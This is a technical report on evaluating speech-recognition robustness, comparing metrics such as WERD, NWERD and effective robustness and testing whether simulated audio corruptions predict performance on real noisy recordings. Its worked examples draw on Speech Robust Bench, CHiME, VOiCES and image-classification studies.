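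Canary has the worst average NWERD of the six Spanish models, 120.3. Without accented speech, its average would be 23.7, second only to Whisper large-v2's 12.8. Capping the WER at 100% would lower Canary's average to about 67, which would still leave it near the bottom. Using the median over the seven categories would put it second again. But a cap scores pages of invented text no worse than an empty transcript, and the failure doesn't show up in the median at all. Reporting accented speech separately would be better, along with the share of recordings whose transcripts are, say, more than twice as long as the reference.

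Dividing by the damage score makes this outlier worse. Shah and colleagues kept accented recordings only if they had good DNSMOS ratings, then used DNSMOS to set the category's weight, so the category was bound to get a low damage score and a high weight. A point lost on accented Spanish counts 3.5 times as much as a point lost on dinner-party speech recorded by a distant microphone. But the score reflects recording quality, not accent strength, so it doesn't measure how hard the speech is to recognize.

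### When formatting counts as an error

Removing punctuation and capital letters before counting errors still leaves differences in how words and numbers are written. For example, if the reference is "mister smith paid twenty dollars" and a recognizer outputs "Mr. Smith paid $20.", the cleaned output is "mr smith paid 20". That counts as two substitutions and a deletion, so the WER is 60% even though the recognizer identified every word correctly.

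Subtracting the clean WER removes such errors if they occur in both transcripts, but it can also make the recognizer look more robust than it is. If noise makes the recognizer return nothing for this sentence, its WER rises by 40 points, from 60% to 100%. For a recognizer that had spelled out the sentence like the reference, the same failure would raise WER by 100 points.

Formatting differences could affect the top of the ranking. Whisper often writes numbers as digits, whereas LibriSpeech spells them out. Whisper's average WER is only 0.8 points higher than Parakeet RNN-T's, so if formatting adds more than that to the difference, Whisper would also be ahead on total WER. Converting numbers, abbreviations and spelling variants to one form before scoring would show whether this is the case.

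With real recordings, subtracting the clean baseline doesn't remove differences in style, because the baseline comes from another collection with its own transcription rules. Conversation includes *gonna*, *mm-hmm* and broken-off words, which transcribers write in different ways. Shah and colleagues reduce this problem a little by dropping party and meeting recordings of fewer than three words, because these are often fillers.

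The result also depends on the choice of baseline. An earlier version of the paper by Shah and colleagues subtracts the WER on clean audiobooks and TED talks from the WER on real recordings, while the 2025 version subtracts only the WER on audiobooks. Whisper large-v2 has a WER of 3.9% on the audiobooks and 8.0% on average over both collections. If the two collections are weighted equally, the model's increase in WER on recordings of the same dinner party is 4.1 points smaller in the earlier version.

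### Other ways to combine the results

One advantage of damage scores is that they don't depend on any recognizer. A new model can't gain or lose because its weaknesses resemble those of a reference system, and the divisors don't become outdated when recognizers improve. Some weighting is unavoidable, since even a plain average gives the most influence to the harshest conditions. Shah and colleagues do state the weighting they use.

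A fixed reference recognizer would be the closest equivalent to AlexNet in ImageNet-C. Zero on the resulting scale would mean that the corruption caused no extra errors. The reference could be DeepSpeech, an older model with a clean WER of 15.1% on LibriSpeech. Dividing each recognizer's LibriSpeech losses by DeepSpeech's in the same six categories, then averaging, ranks the nine models above in almost the same order as the plain WERD. Only the last two swap places in the ranking, with Whisper base at 59% of DeepSpeech's loss and wav2vec 2.0 large at 60%.

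The reference has to fail at least a little in every condition. MMS shows no loss on computer-generated TED talks, so using it as the reference would mean dividing by zero. An accurate modern recognizer would also make a poor reference, because tiny differences in its few errors would cause large changes in the weights.

The share of words that listeners miss would be a more meaningful baseline than a reference model's error rate, but it is also close to zero for mild corruptions, so subtracting it works better than dividing by it. If people miss 3% of the words in a noisy room and a recognizer gets 11% wrong, the recognizer's excess error is 8 percentage points. The same calculation works in a quiet room, where people miss 1%. The comparison requires people and recognizers to transcribe the same files under the same scoring rules.

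Ratios avoid the choice of divisor in a different way. Let $W_c$ be a recognizer's WER under corruption $c$, $D_c$ any positive divisor and $n$ the number of corruptions. The geometric mean of the divided scores is

$$\left(\prod_{c}\frac{W_c}{D_c}\right)^{1/n}=\frac{\left(\prod_c W_c\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_c D_c\right)^{1/n}}.$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every recognizer, so the ranking is the same whether we divide by AlexNet-style errors, by damage scores or not at all. Across the nine English categories, using LibriSpeech for the simulated ones, Parakeet RNN-T has a geometric mean of 8.0%, and Whisper large-v2 and Parakeet CTC both have about 10%.

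The drawback of this method is that it treats equal ratios equally, so an increase in WER from 1% to 2% raises the score as much as an increase from 30% to 60%, although most users would hardly notice the first change. A WER of zero in any category would also make the whole score zero. The method doesn't work with WERD, which can be zero or negative.

A buyer with a particular use in mind doesn't need these corrections. If a device spends 70% of its time in quiet rooms, 20% near a television and 10% in a busy kitchen, its expected error rate is the average of the WERs in those settings, weighted by those shares. This follows ImageNet-C's definition of corruption robustness.

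Benchmark maintainers don't know who will use their results, so they can't supply those shares. They can publish the clean WER and the WER for every condition and level, which is enough for anyone to calculate an average with their own weights. If a leaderboard needs one number, the geometric mean of WER is easier to defend than NWERD, provided all transcripts use the same formatting and accented speech has its own column.

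## What it takes for one robustness score to predict another

A score on digitally damaged audiobooks is useful to most people only if it predicts how well a recognizer will work on real calls and in kitchens. The claim is that among models equally accurate on clean data, those that do better under simulated damage also do better under *natural distribution shifts*, which are differences that come from how people recorded or collected the data, not from editing the files. Image researchers have tested this claim on far more models than the speech benchmarks compare.

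### Why a raw correlation is not enough

A good classifier usually beats a poor one on clean photographs, noisy photographs and photographs from a new source. Scores on any two of these will therefore correlate across models, even if resistance to noise does not help with the new source.

Gu and colleagues had found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under color corruptions and accuracy on video frames. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) took clean accuracy into account, used more carefully checked videos, and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. One of their classifiers, trained on images with altered color saturation, lost 1 point of accuracy under that corruption, while an ordinary classifier lost 12. On neighboring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost 19.

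Model size also confounds robustness scores. Larger image classifiers did better on *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that changes images gradually, but partly because they were more accurate to begin with.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues separate the two with *effective robustness*, a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that its clean score predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

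The prediction $\beta$ comes from a straight line through the scores of ordinary models, which trained on the standard data without any special measures for robustness. The line fits best after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Their published scores are enough for a small version of the calculation. Of two ordinary networks, ResNet-18 classifies 69.8% of clean images and 35.0% of corrupted images correctly, and ResNet-152 classifies 78.3% and 47.8%. The line through these two points has $w=1.185$ and $b=-1.609$. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily distorted images, using two methods called DeepAugment and AugMix, has a clean accuracy of 75.8%. For that clean accuracy, the line predicts 43.7% on corrupted images. The network reaches 58.3%, so its effective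 robustness is 14.6 points. The published figure on ImageNet-C corruptions, from a line through all the ordinary models, is 14.2.

The same network has an effective robustness of −0.1 points on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. It does about as well there as an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy.

A model with high effective robustness can still be a poor choice. Some networks trained against adversarial attacks do much better on difficult video frames than their clean accuracy predicts, but their clean accuracy is so low that an ordinary network still beats them on those frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the raw change in accuracy on shifted data that a training method brings.

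### A version for word error rate

The logit needs a score between 0% and 100%, and WER can go higher. A logarithm avoids the problem and is almost the same as the logit for small error rates. Because lower WER is better, the subtraction also has to be reversed:

$$\rho(f)=\beta\big(\mathrm{WER}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)-\mathrm{WER}_{\text{shifted}}(f),\qquad \ln\beta(x)=w\ln x+b.$$

Suppose ordinary recognizers with clean WERs of 2% and 8% have WERs of 10% and 30% in kitchen noise. For a recognizer with a clean WER of 4%, the line predicts a WER of 17.3% in the same noise. If its measured WER is 13%, its effective robustness is 4.3 points. This form is only a proposal, and anyone who uses it should first check that ordinary recognizers fall near a straight line on the logarithmic scale.

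WERD makes the stronger assumption that equally robust recognizers lose the same number of points. In the example, the two ordinary recognizers lose 8 and 22 points, so the first would be rated far more robust under WERD, although both perform exactly as their clean scores predict.

The choice of clean test also affects which models look robust. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the clean test came from YFCC. A model does worse on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, so its predicted score on the shifted test is lower and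 its actual score looks better by comparison.

Their remedy is to predict the shifted score from two clean scores at once:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b.$$

In another of their comparisons, this cut the apparent advantage of ImageNet models on a set of small photographs from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same problem applies to speech. A recognizer trained on audiobooks has an unusually low WER on LibriSpeech, so a baseline that uses only LibriSpeech would predict too low a WER for it on other test sets.

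### What 204 image classifiers showed

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions, including 38 versions of image corruptions and seven natural shifts. For the models outside the baseline group, they then correlated effective robustness under simulated damage with effective robustness on each natural test. These are some of the results:

| Natural test | What it contains | All corruptions, averaged | Brightness | Gaussian blur | Gaussian noise | Contrast |
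|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet-Vid | Single video frames | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| YTBB | Single video frames | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-Vid | Hardest of several similar frames | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.61 |
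| YTBB | Hardest of several similar frames | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.62 | −0.54 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" concludes that current measures of simulated robustness predict natural robustness at most weakly. That is fair for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but the correlations of 0.50 to 0.65 on the video tests are moderate. Corruptions may predict the video results better because video frames are compressed and sometimes slightly blurred.

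Brightness and Gaussian blur predict scores on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet better than the average does, but they predict scores on the hardest video frames much worse. No single corruption predicts all seven well. The negative values for contrast probably come from the adversarially trained networks, which handle small changes between frames well but low contrast badly.

Training on a corruption that predicts well doesn't necessarily help. For example, the ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness has an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2. The correlations also depend on software details. Gaussian blur's correlation with ObjectNet is 0.40 when the researchers use the published, JPEG-compressed files, but −0.07 when they blur the images with their own program and don't save them as JPEGs.

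ImageNetV2 also has very little variation left to predict. Clean accuracy explains almost all the differences between ordinary models there, and the published models' effective robustness ranges only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can move a score by half a point, which limits how high any correlation could be.

My main reservation is that the natural tests used, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, are not real-world versions of noise, blur or fog. A network that handles noise well has no obvious advantage in recognizing a chair lying on its side. These results are therefore strong evidence against a general robustness score, but much weaker evidence against simulated blur as a test of robustness to real blur.

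### Corruptions that overlap

An average can also predict poorly because it counts one weakness several times. To look for such overlap among 40 image corruptions, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, trained a separate small network on each corruption and measured how much that training helped with the others.

They calculate an overlap score for each pair of corruptions. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 40% of its clean accuracy in noise, a network trained on noise keeps 80%, and one trained on blur keeps 60%. Training on blur then brings half the benefit of training on noise. If training on noise brings a quarter of the benefit of training on blur when the networks are tested on blur, the overlap score is the average of the two fractions, 0.375. Negative averages count as zero.

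A clustering program sorted the 40 corruptions into six groups by their overlap scores. Five of the groups roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and color, and the sixth is a mixture. To check the groups, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 other models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between the losses from two corruptions was 0.67 within a group and 0.10 between groups. A model that is robust to one blur will probably be robust to another, but its score on blurs is a poor guide to how it handles a change of color.

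They then built thousands of small benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from the groups. With six corruptions, the average correlation with five natural test sets rose from 0.668 for benchmarks that drew on two groups to 0.716 for those that drew on all six. ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions, averages 0.702. The largest balanced benchmarks had three corruptions from each group:

| Natural test | ImageNet-C | Balanced, 18 corruptions |
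|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.748 |

A balanced set of corruptions predicts robustness to renditions, drawings and ImageNet-A better than ImageNet-C does, though ImageNet-C is still the better predictor for ImageNetV2. The average gain is modest, but choosing a balanced set takes little effort.

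These correlations look much higher than Taori's. Laugros and colleagues report 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, whereas Taori's average over corruptions is 0.25. The two studies use different models and different measures. Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy, the image equivalent of WERD, which compares models fairly only if their clean scores are similar. They write that their models' clean scores are comparable, but the models range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101. In Taori's list, a ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 69.8% and loses 34.8 points to corruptions, while a large ResNeXt-101 has a clean accuracy of up to 84.2% and loses 21.0 points. If the stronger networks also lose less on natural tests, the two drops will correlate for that reason alone. The study is therefore good evidence for balancing a benchmark across groups, but it can't refute Taori's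 result.

The method would suit speech, where lists of corruptions are just as unbalanced. For example, in the version of SpeechCmd-C that consists mostly of filters, overlap scores would show how many filters are worth keeping.

### Simulated blur against real blur

A more direct test compares each simulated corruption with its real counterpart. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and tested ten networks on them and on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs.

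| Network | Clean error | Simulated blur, error | Real blur, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| + more training data (ImageNet-21K) | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| + self-attention | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| + adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| + speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| + style transfer | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| + AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
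| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare only the rankings, but their figures can be used to check the claim with clean accuracy held constant. Without the adversarially trained network, whose clean error is about twice that of the others, the correlation between results on simulated and real blur is 0.94. Adjusting for the small remaining differences in clean error raises it to 0.97. The claim therefore holds for blur among these nine networks, most of which are variants of a single design.

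The networks rank in nearly the same order on simulated and real blur, but a 10-point improvement on simulated blur goes with an improvement of only about 3 points on real blur. The simulated test therefore greatly exaggerates the differences between networks.

The same training methods hardly helped with differences that don't resemble a corruption. Networks trained to classify storefronts in North America made roughly twice as many errors in France. For a plain ResNet-50, the error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the French error rate by only 1.3 points, and DeepAugment raised it.

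### Weather, cameras and web-scale training

Later work suggests that a match has to be tested separately for each corruption. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the models' scores under ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity 3 with their scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night.

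| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

These correlations use raw scores, so the high ones may partly reflect which models are better overall. The low ones are more informative, because even differences in overall model quality didn't make them high. Simulated frost predicts performance in real fog better than simulated fog does. The brightness corruption was an unlikely substitute for night because it makes pictures lighter.

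Another approach is to create real damage under controlled conditions. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the lights on or off and with different camera settings. The photographs have real sensor noise and poor exposure, but the content of each picture is known and stays the same.

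Scores on simulated corruptions may also become less predictive as training sets grow. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that web images already contain blur and JPEG artifacts, so most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to models trained on them. Scores on these older benchmarks are approaching their ceiling, and it is unclear whether the models have become more robust in general or were just trained on similar corruptions. Speech recognizers trained on web audio have likewise been exposed to plenty of compression, echo and background noise.

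### What the speech test would need

A speech version would calculate each recognizer's effective robustness twice, once for a simulated corruption and once for real recordings with the same kind of damage, and then correlate the two across recognizers.

Testing whether one robustness score predicts another would require many recognizers. Speech Robust Bench has nine main ones for English. If nine independent models gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87, which includes both a weak negative correlation and a strong positive one. With 50 models, it would run from 0.26 to 0.68. Several sizes of Whisper also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated recognizers, because they share a design and training data.

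Some of these models have to be ordinary ones, trained without added noise, to provide the baseline. Such models are harder to find for speech than for images because adding noise to the training data is so common in speech. Researchers could train their own on different amounts of clean speech, much as Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on parts of a dataset to get a wide range of accuracies. Every recognizer would also need scores on clean speech from at least two collections, such as audiobooks and talks, and a separate score for each simulated corruption at each severity level.

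The real recordings are the main expense. To test simulated kitchen noise, researchers need recordings of people talking in kitchens, with reliable transcripts. Ideally, the same people would also read the same sentences in a quiet room. Otherwise accents, vocabulary and microphones change along with the noise. Researchers could instead play clean recordings through a loudspeaker in a real kitchen, much as Baek photographed a screen. This would be cheaper and would keep the words identical. But it would miss how people raise their voices and change their speech in noise, so at least some of the recordings should be of people speaking live.

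## What real recordings show about simulated corruptions

Speech Robust Bench contains much of the material for such a test, because Shah and colleagues ran the same recognizers on corrupted audiobooks and on real recordings of meetings (AMI) and dinner parties (CHiME-6). Each figure in the table is the rise in WER over clean LibriSpeech, in percentage points. "Room effects" are the benchmark's simulated rooms, measured rooms and single echo, all added to LibriSpeech by software.

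| Recognizer | Room effects (software) | Meetings, lapel microphone | Meetings, room microphone | Dinner parties, lapel | Dinner parties, room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.0 | 15.9 | 29.3 | 21.6 | 48.6 |
| Whisper medium | 3.8 | 15.8 | 29.2 | 22.8 | 50.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 8.0 | 17.0 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 55.9 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 9.1 | 13.6 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 53.4 |
| Canary 1B | 9.3 | 13.9 | 31.7 | 28.8 | 55.6 |
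| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 14.4 | 26.2 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 81.6 |
| Whisper base | 14.5 | 19.1 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 83.4 |
| HuBERT XL | 14.7 | 27.6 | 51.1 | 54.6 | 81.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 21.8 | 30.8 | 59.6 | 61.7 | 86.9 |

Recognizers that cope well with simulated rooms mostly cope well with real ones, but the simulated effects are much smaller than the real ones. Simulated room effects make Whisper large-v2 only 3.0 points worse, while moving from a lapel microphone to one across the room makes it 13.4 points worse in meetings and 27.0 points worse at dinner parties. Even on the lapel recordings, which contain little echo, it does 16 to 22 points worse than on audiobooks, presumably because people at a table interrupt each other, mumble and leave sentences unfinished.

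Shah and colleagues emphasize that the top model on Speech Robust Bench differs from the top model on the Open ASR Leaderboard, which ranks recognizers by their errors on several public collections of real speech. Whisper large-v2 ranked first on Speech Robust Bench but tenth on the leaderboard, and Canary, which led the leaderboard, ranked fifth on Speech Robust Bench. They conclude that their benchmark tests robustness more rigorously.

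But part of the reversal comes from the scoring. Speech Robust Bench measures how far each model's error rate rises above its rate on clean speech, which is 1.7% for Canary and 3.9% for Whisper. Adding that baseline back gives the error rate a user would see. Canary is then ahead on accented English (6.3% against 7.6%) and on meetings recorded with lapel microphones (15.6% against 19.8%). The two are level on meetings recorded across the room, and Whisper is ahead by about 5 points on dinner-party recordings. These results give little reason to prefer the benchmark's winner for a meeting room.

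### Do the simulated corruptions rank recognizers correctly?

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ recognizers whose ranks in the two orderings differ by $d_i$ places,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

with a small correction for ties.

The correlations below were calculated for this report from Shah and colleagues' published results. The first column uses their nine main English recognizers and the NWERD for meetings and dinner parties recorded at a distance. For example, Parakeet RNN-T ranks third on room effects and fifth on the real recordings. Parakeet CTC and Canary each rank one place higher on the real recordings, and two recognizers with adjacent ranks on room effects tie there. The squared rank differences sum to 6.5, so $\rho$ is $1-39/720$,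 or 0.95.

The other two columns cover 21 recognizers, with simulated corruptions applied only to LibriSpeech. The first compares the loss from these corruptions with the loss on meetings recorded by the room microphone, and the second compares it with the extra loss when the room microphone replaces the lapel microphone.

| Predictor | 9 recognizers, meetings and parties | 21 recognizers, meetings | 21 recognizers, extra loss from distance |
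|---|---|---|---|
| Room effects | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Environmental noise | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Special effects | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| White noise | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Audio processing | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Clean WER | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Real accented speech | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The high correlations in the first column are weak evidence. Three of the nine recognizers are versions of Whisper, two are versions of Parakeet and two are versions of wav2vec 2.0. Both wav2vec models and HuBERT XL also learned to transcribe from the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The nine fall into a strong group of five and a weak group of four, and any test that separates the groups will produce a high correlation. Among the strong five alone, the correlation is −0.70 for white noise and 0.70 for room effects, and a random ordering would match or beat the room effects result 12% of the time.

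The second column shows a different problem. Real accented speech predicts losses in meetings better than simulated rooms do, although Shah and colleagues chose accented recordings with good sound quality. To see what room effects add, we can hold the accent ranking constant with a partial correlation:

$$\rho_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}.$$

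Here $x$ is room effects, $y$ is meetings and $z$ is accented speech. The three correlations are $\rho_{xy}=0.842$, $\rho_{xz}=0.895$ and $\rho_{yz}=0.926$, which give a partial correlation of 0.08. Once we know how well a recognizer handles accents, we learn almost nothing more about how it handles meetings from its score on simulated rooms. This may be partly because many of the people in AMI's meetings are not native speakers of English. Varied training data probably also helps recognizers with accents, echoes and conversation alike.

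The third column is more encouraging. The lapel and room microphones recorded the same meetings, so subtracting one loss from the other removes the effects of accents, vocabulary and interruptions and leaves mostly the effect of distance. Room effects predict this difference better than accented speech does (0.95 against 0.83), and their correlation with it is still 0.83 when accent is held constant. Environmental noise predicts it about as well as room effects do, which makes sense because a distant microphone also picks up more noise relative to the voice.

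The pattern does not hold at dinner parties, where the correlation between room effects and the extra loss from distance is −0.05. One cause is that weak recognizers already do so badly at the lapel microphone that they can't get much worse across the room. A Conformer model from the SpeechBrain library, for example, is already 74 points worse there than its clean score. This is only part of the explanation, because the correlation is still just 0.17 among the eight recognizers that lose less than 65 points at the distant microphone, compared with 0.87 for the same eight in meetings. These eight differ little at dinner parties, with extra losses of 27 to 34 points, and CHiME-6 has only eight test speakers. Party guests also walk around, cook and talk over each other, which none of the benchmark's room effects imitate.

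### Real and simulated noise in CHiME and REVERB

Speech researchers compared simulated with real test sets well before Speech Robust Bench. In the CHiME-3 dataset, people read sentences to a tablet with six microphones on a bus, in a café, in a pedestrian area and beside a street. A simulated version mixes speech recorded in a quiet booth with noise from the same kinds of places. *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* (Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) used this dataset and found that most methods performed consistently on real and simulated data. The exception was a form of beamforming, which combines several microphones to isolate one talker. This matters little for benchmarks such as Speech Robust Bench, whose recognizers receive only one channel.

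The REVERB challenge also had a simulated and a real part. Both had steady noise at an SNR of about 20 dB, so most of the degradation came from reverberation. *A summary of the REVERB challenge* (Kinoshita, Delcroix and colleagues, 2016) reports that 49 recognition systems were entered. The two parts used different speakers, so a gap between a system's two scores does not come from the simulation alone.

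Those systems are long out of date, but newer ones have been tested on CHiME-4, which succeeded CHiME-3 and reuses its recordings. *Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 11 existing recognizers, including Whisper large-v3, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-ASR. Their average WER is 6.3% on the real recordings and 8.1% on the simulated ones, so here the simulation is slightly too hard. The recognizers' rankings on the two sets have a correlation of 0.68, which rises to 0.87 without Gemini 3 Flash, the only recognizer that does better on the simulated set.

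The simulation is much worse at ranking places. These are Qwen3-ASR's word error rates on the evaluation set:

| Place | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Café | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Pedestrian area | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Street | 4.9% | 8.6% |

The bus is the hardest location in the real recordings but the easiest in the simulated ones, and the same is true on the development set. One possible reason is that people beside a busy street speak louder and more clearly, whereas the simulated recordings use speech from a quiet booth. The tablet also shakes on a bus, which may make the real recordings there harder. A team that used the simulated set to decide where its product needed work would have chosen the wrong location to work on first.

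### Clean scores and other collections

To look beyond a clean score, researchers can test models on several collections of real speech as well as on simulated corruptions. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) found that models trained on one collection often did badly on others, but that the average WER over enough public collections was a good guide to performance on real noisy speech. Adding noise and reverberation to the training data also helped models on collections they had not seen, which is indirect evidence that simulated corruptions have something in common with real ones.

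*ASR in German* (2022) reports a recommendation to test English recognizers on at least telephone conversations (Switchboard), volunteers' recordings (Common Voice) and TED talks. The study ran six open models on 13 German datasets and, like earlier work it cites, found that recognizers sometimes produced repetitive nonsense on unfamiliar kinds of audio.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, makes the same case using effective robustness. It compares a Whisper model with a wav2vec 2.0 model whose WER on clean LibriSpeech was almost identical. On the other datasets, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. Unlike Whisper, the wav2vec 2.0 model had been trained specifically on LibriSpeech, so its score there overstated its accuracy on other speech.

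They also compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech, using LibriSpeech recordings with added noise. At an SNR of 40 dB, many of the 14 beat Whisper. With recorded pub noise at an SNR below 10 dB, none did. The simulated test agreed with the real recordings only at high noise levels. At 40 dB, it measured little beyond the clean score, and the main text of Speech Robust Bench gives 40 dB as its mildest level of environmental noise.

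### When a recognizer has learned the test set

A clean baseline can also be wrong because the reference transcripts contain mistakes. Lebryk and colleagues checked the transcripts of VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches by having four recognizers transcribe each recording, and counted an error when all four disagreed with the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 errors, affecting about 3% of the words.

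They then checked how often each of their 11 models reproduced these errors. The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of them. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Since about 3% of the reference words are wrong, a recognizer can get a WER below 3% only by reproducing some of the errors.

The models can evidently recognize the words they leave out. When Lebryk and colleagues added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each recording, the share of errors that Cohere-Transcribe copied fell from 30% to 6%. Adding another VoxPopuli clip instead made no difference. The sound of the recording seems to determine which transcription habits the model follows.

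Noise can also stop a model from copying errors in the reference transcripts, which distorts any score based on a clean baseline. With white noise at 10 dB, Canary-Qwen's copying fell from 22% of the reference errors to 3%. If these errors make up 3% of the words, copying fewer of them raises its measured WER by about $0.19\times3$, or 0.6 points, which a benchmark would record as a loss of robustness. Cohere-Transcribe copied 29% with or without the noise, so its WERD does not include this extra loss. Noise at 10 dB otherwise has little effect on these models, so 0.6 points could be a large part of the measured difference between them.

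LibriSpeech is the source of most of the simulated English in Speech Robust Bench. When Lebryk and colleagues silenced a spoken number in a LibriSpeech recording, the best models still wrote the right number up to about 40% of the time. Several did so slightly more often on LibriSpeech than on new audiobooks by readers they could not have encountered in training. A burst of noise over a word may therefore reduce accuracy less in LibriSpeech than in an unpublished recording.

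A benchmark can avoid this problem by using recordings newer than the models. On parliamentary speeches from June 2026, Cohere-Transcribe copied only 12% of the reference errors. Models that had rarely copied errors before copied more of them (Kimi-Audio went from 3% to 14%), so the gap between the two groups mostly closed. The new speeches came from the same parliament as the earlier ones, so a benchmark doesn't need a different kind of speech.

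### Damage that arrives in combination

The VOiCES collection comes close to isolating the effects of real rooms. Its makers played LibriSpeech recordings through a loudspeaker in four rooms, with babble, music or television from other loudspeakers, and recorded the result with microphones at several distances. The words and voices are therefore the same in every condition. Xie and colleagues report Qwen3-ASR's WER for each condition. The last column is this report's own calculation, which adds the separate WER increases from distance and from babble to the WER for the quiet, close recordings.

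| Room | Close, quiet | Far, quiet | Close, babble | Far, babble | If the losses simply added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 7.7% | 46.6% | 14.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 54.0% | 3.5% |

In room 4, distance and babble each add less than a point, but together they add 52. Qwen3-ASR would appear almost perfect in that room on a benchmark that tested them separately.

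This result can occur without any special interaction between echo and noise, because the SNR falls with distance. Babble that was harmless at the close microphone can be louder than the voice at a distant one. A simulator that sets the SNR to 10 dB at every distance leaves this out. A more realistic simulator would fix the loudness of the talker and the noise and place both in a simulated room, so that the SNR depends on the microphone's position.

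Xie and colleagues instead combine seven kinds of damage: noise, distance, obstruction (such as a closed door), strong echo, re-recording from another device, electronic distortion and dropouts. They use at most one of distance, obstruction and strong echo at a time, because each describes a different path from talker to microphone. The other four can be combined with any of these or with each other. This gives 54 scenarios with up to five kinds of damage at once.

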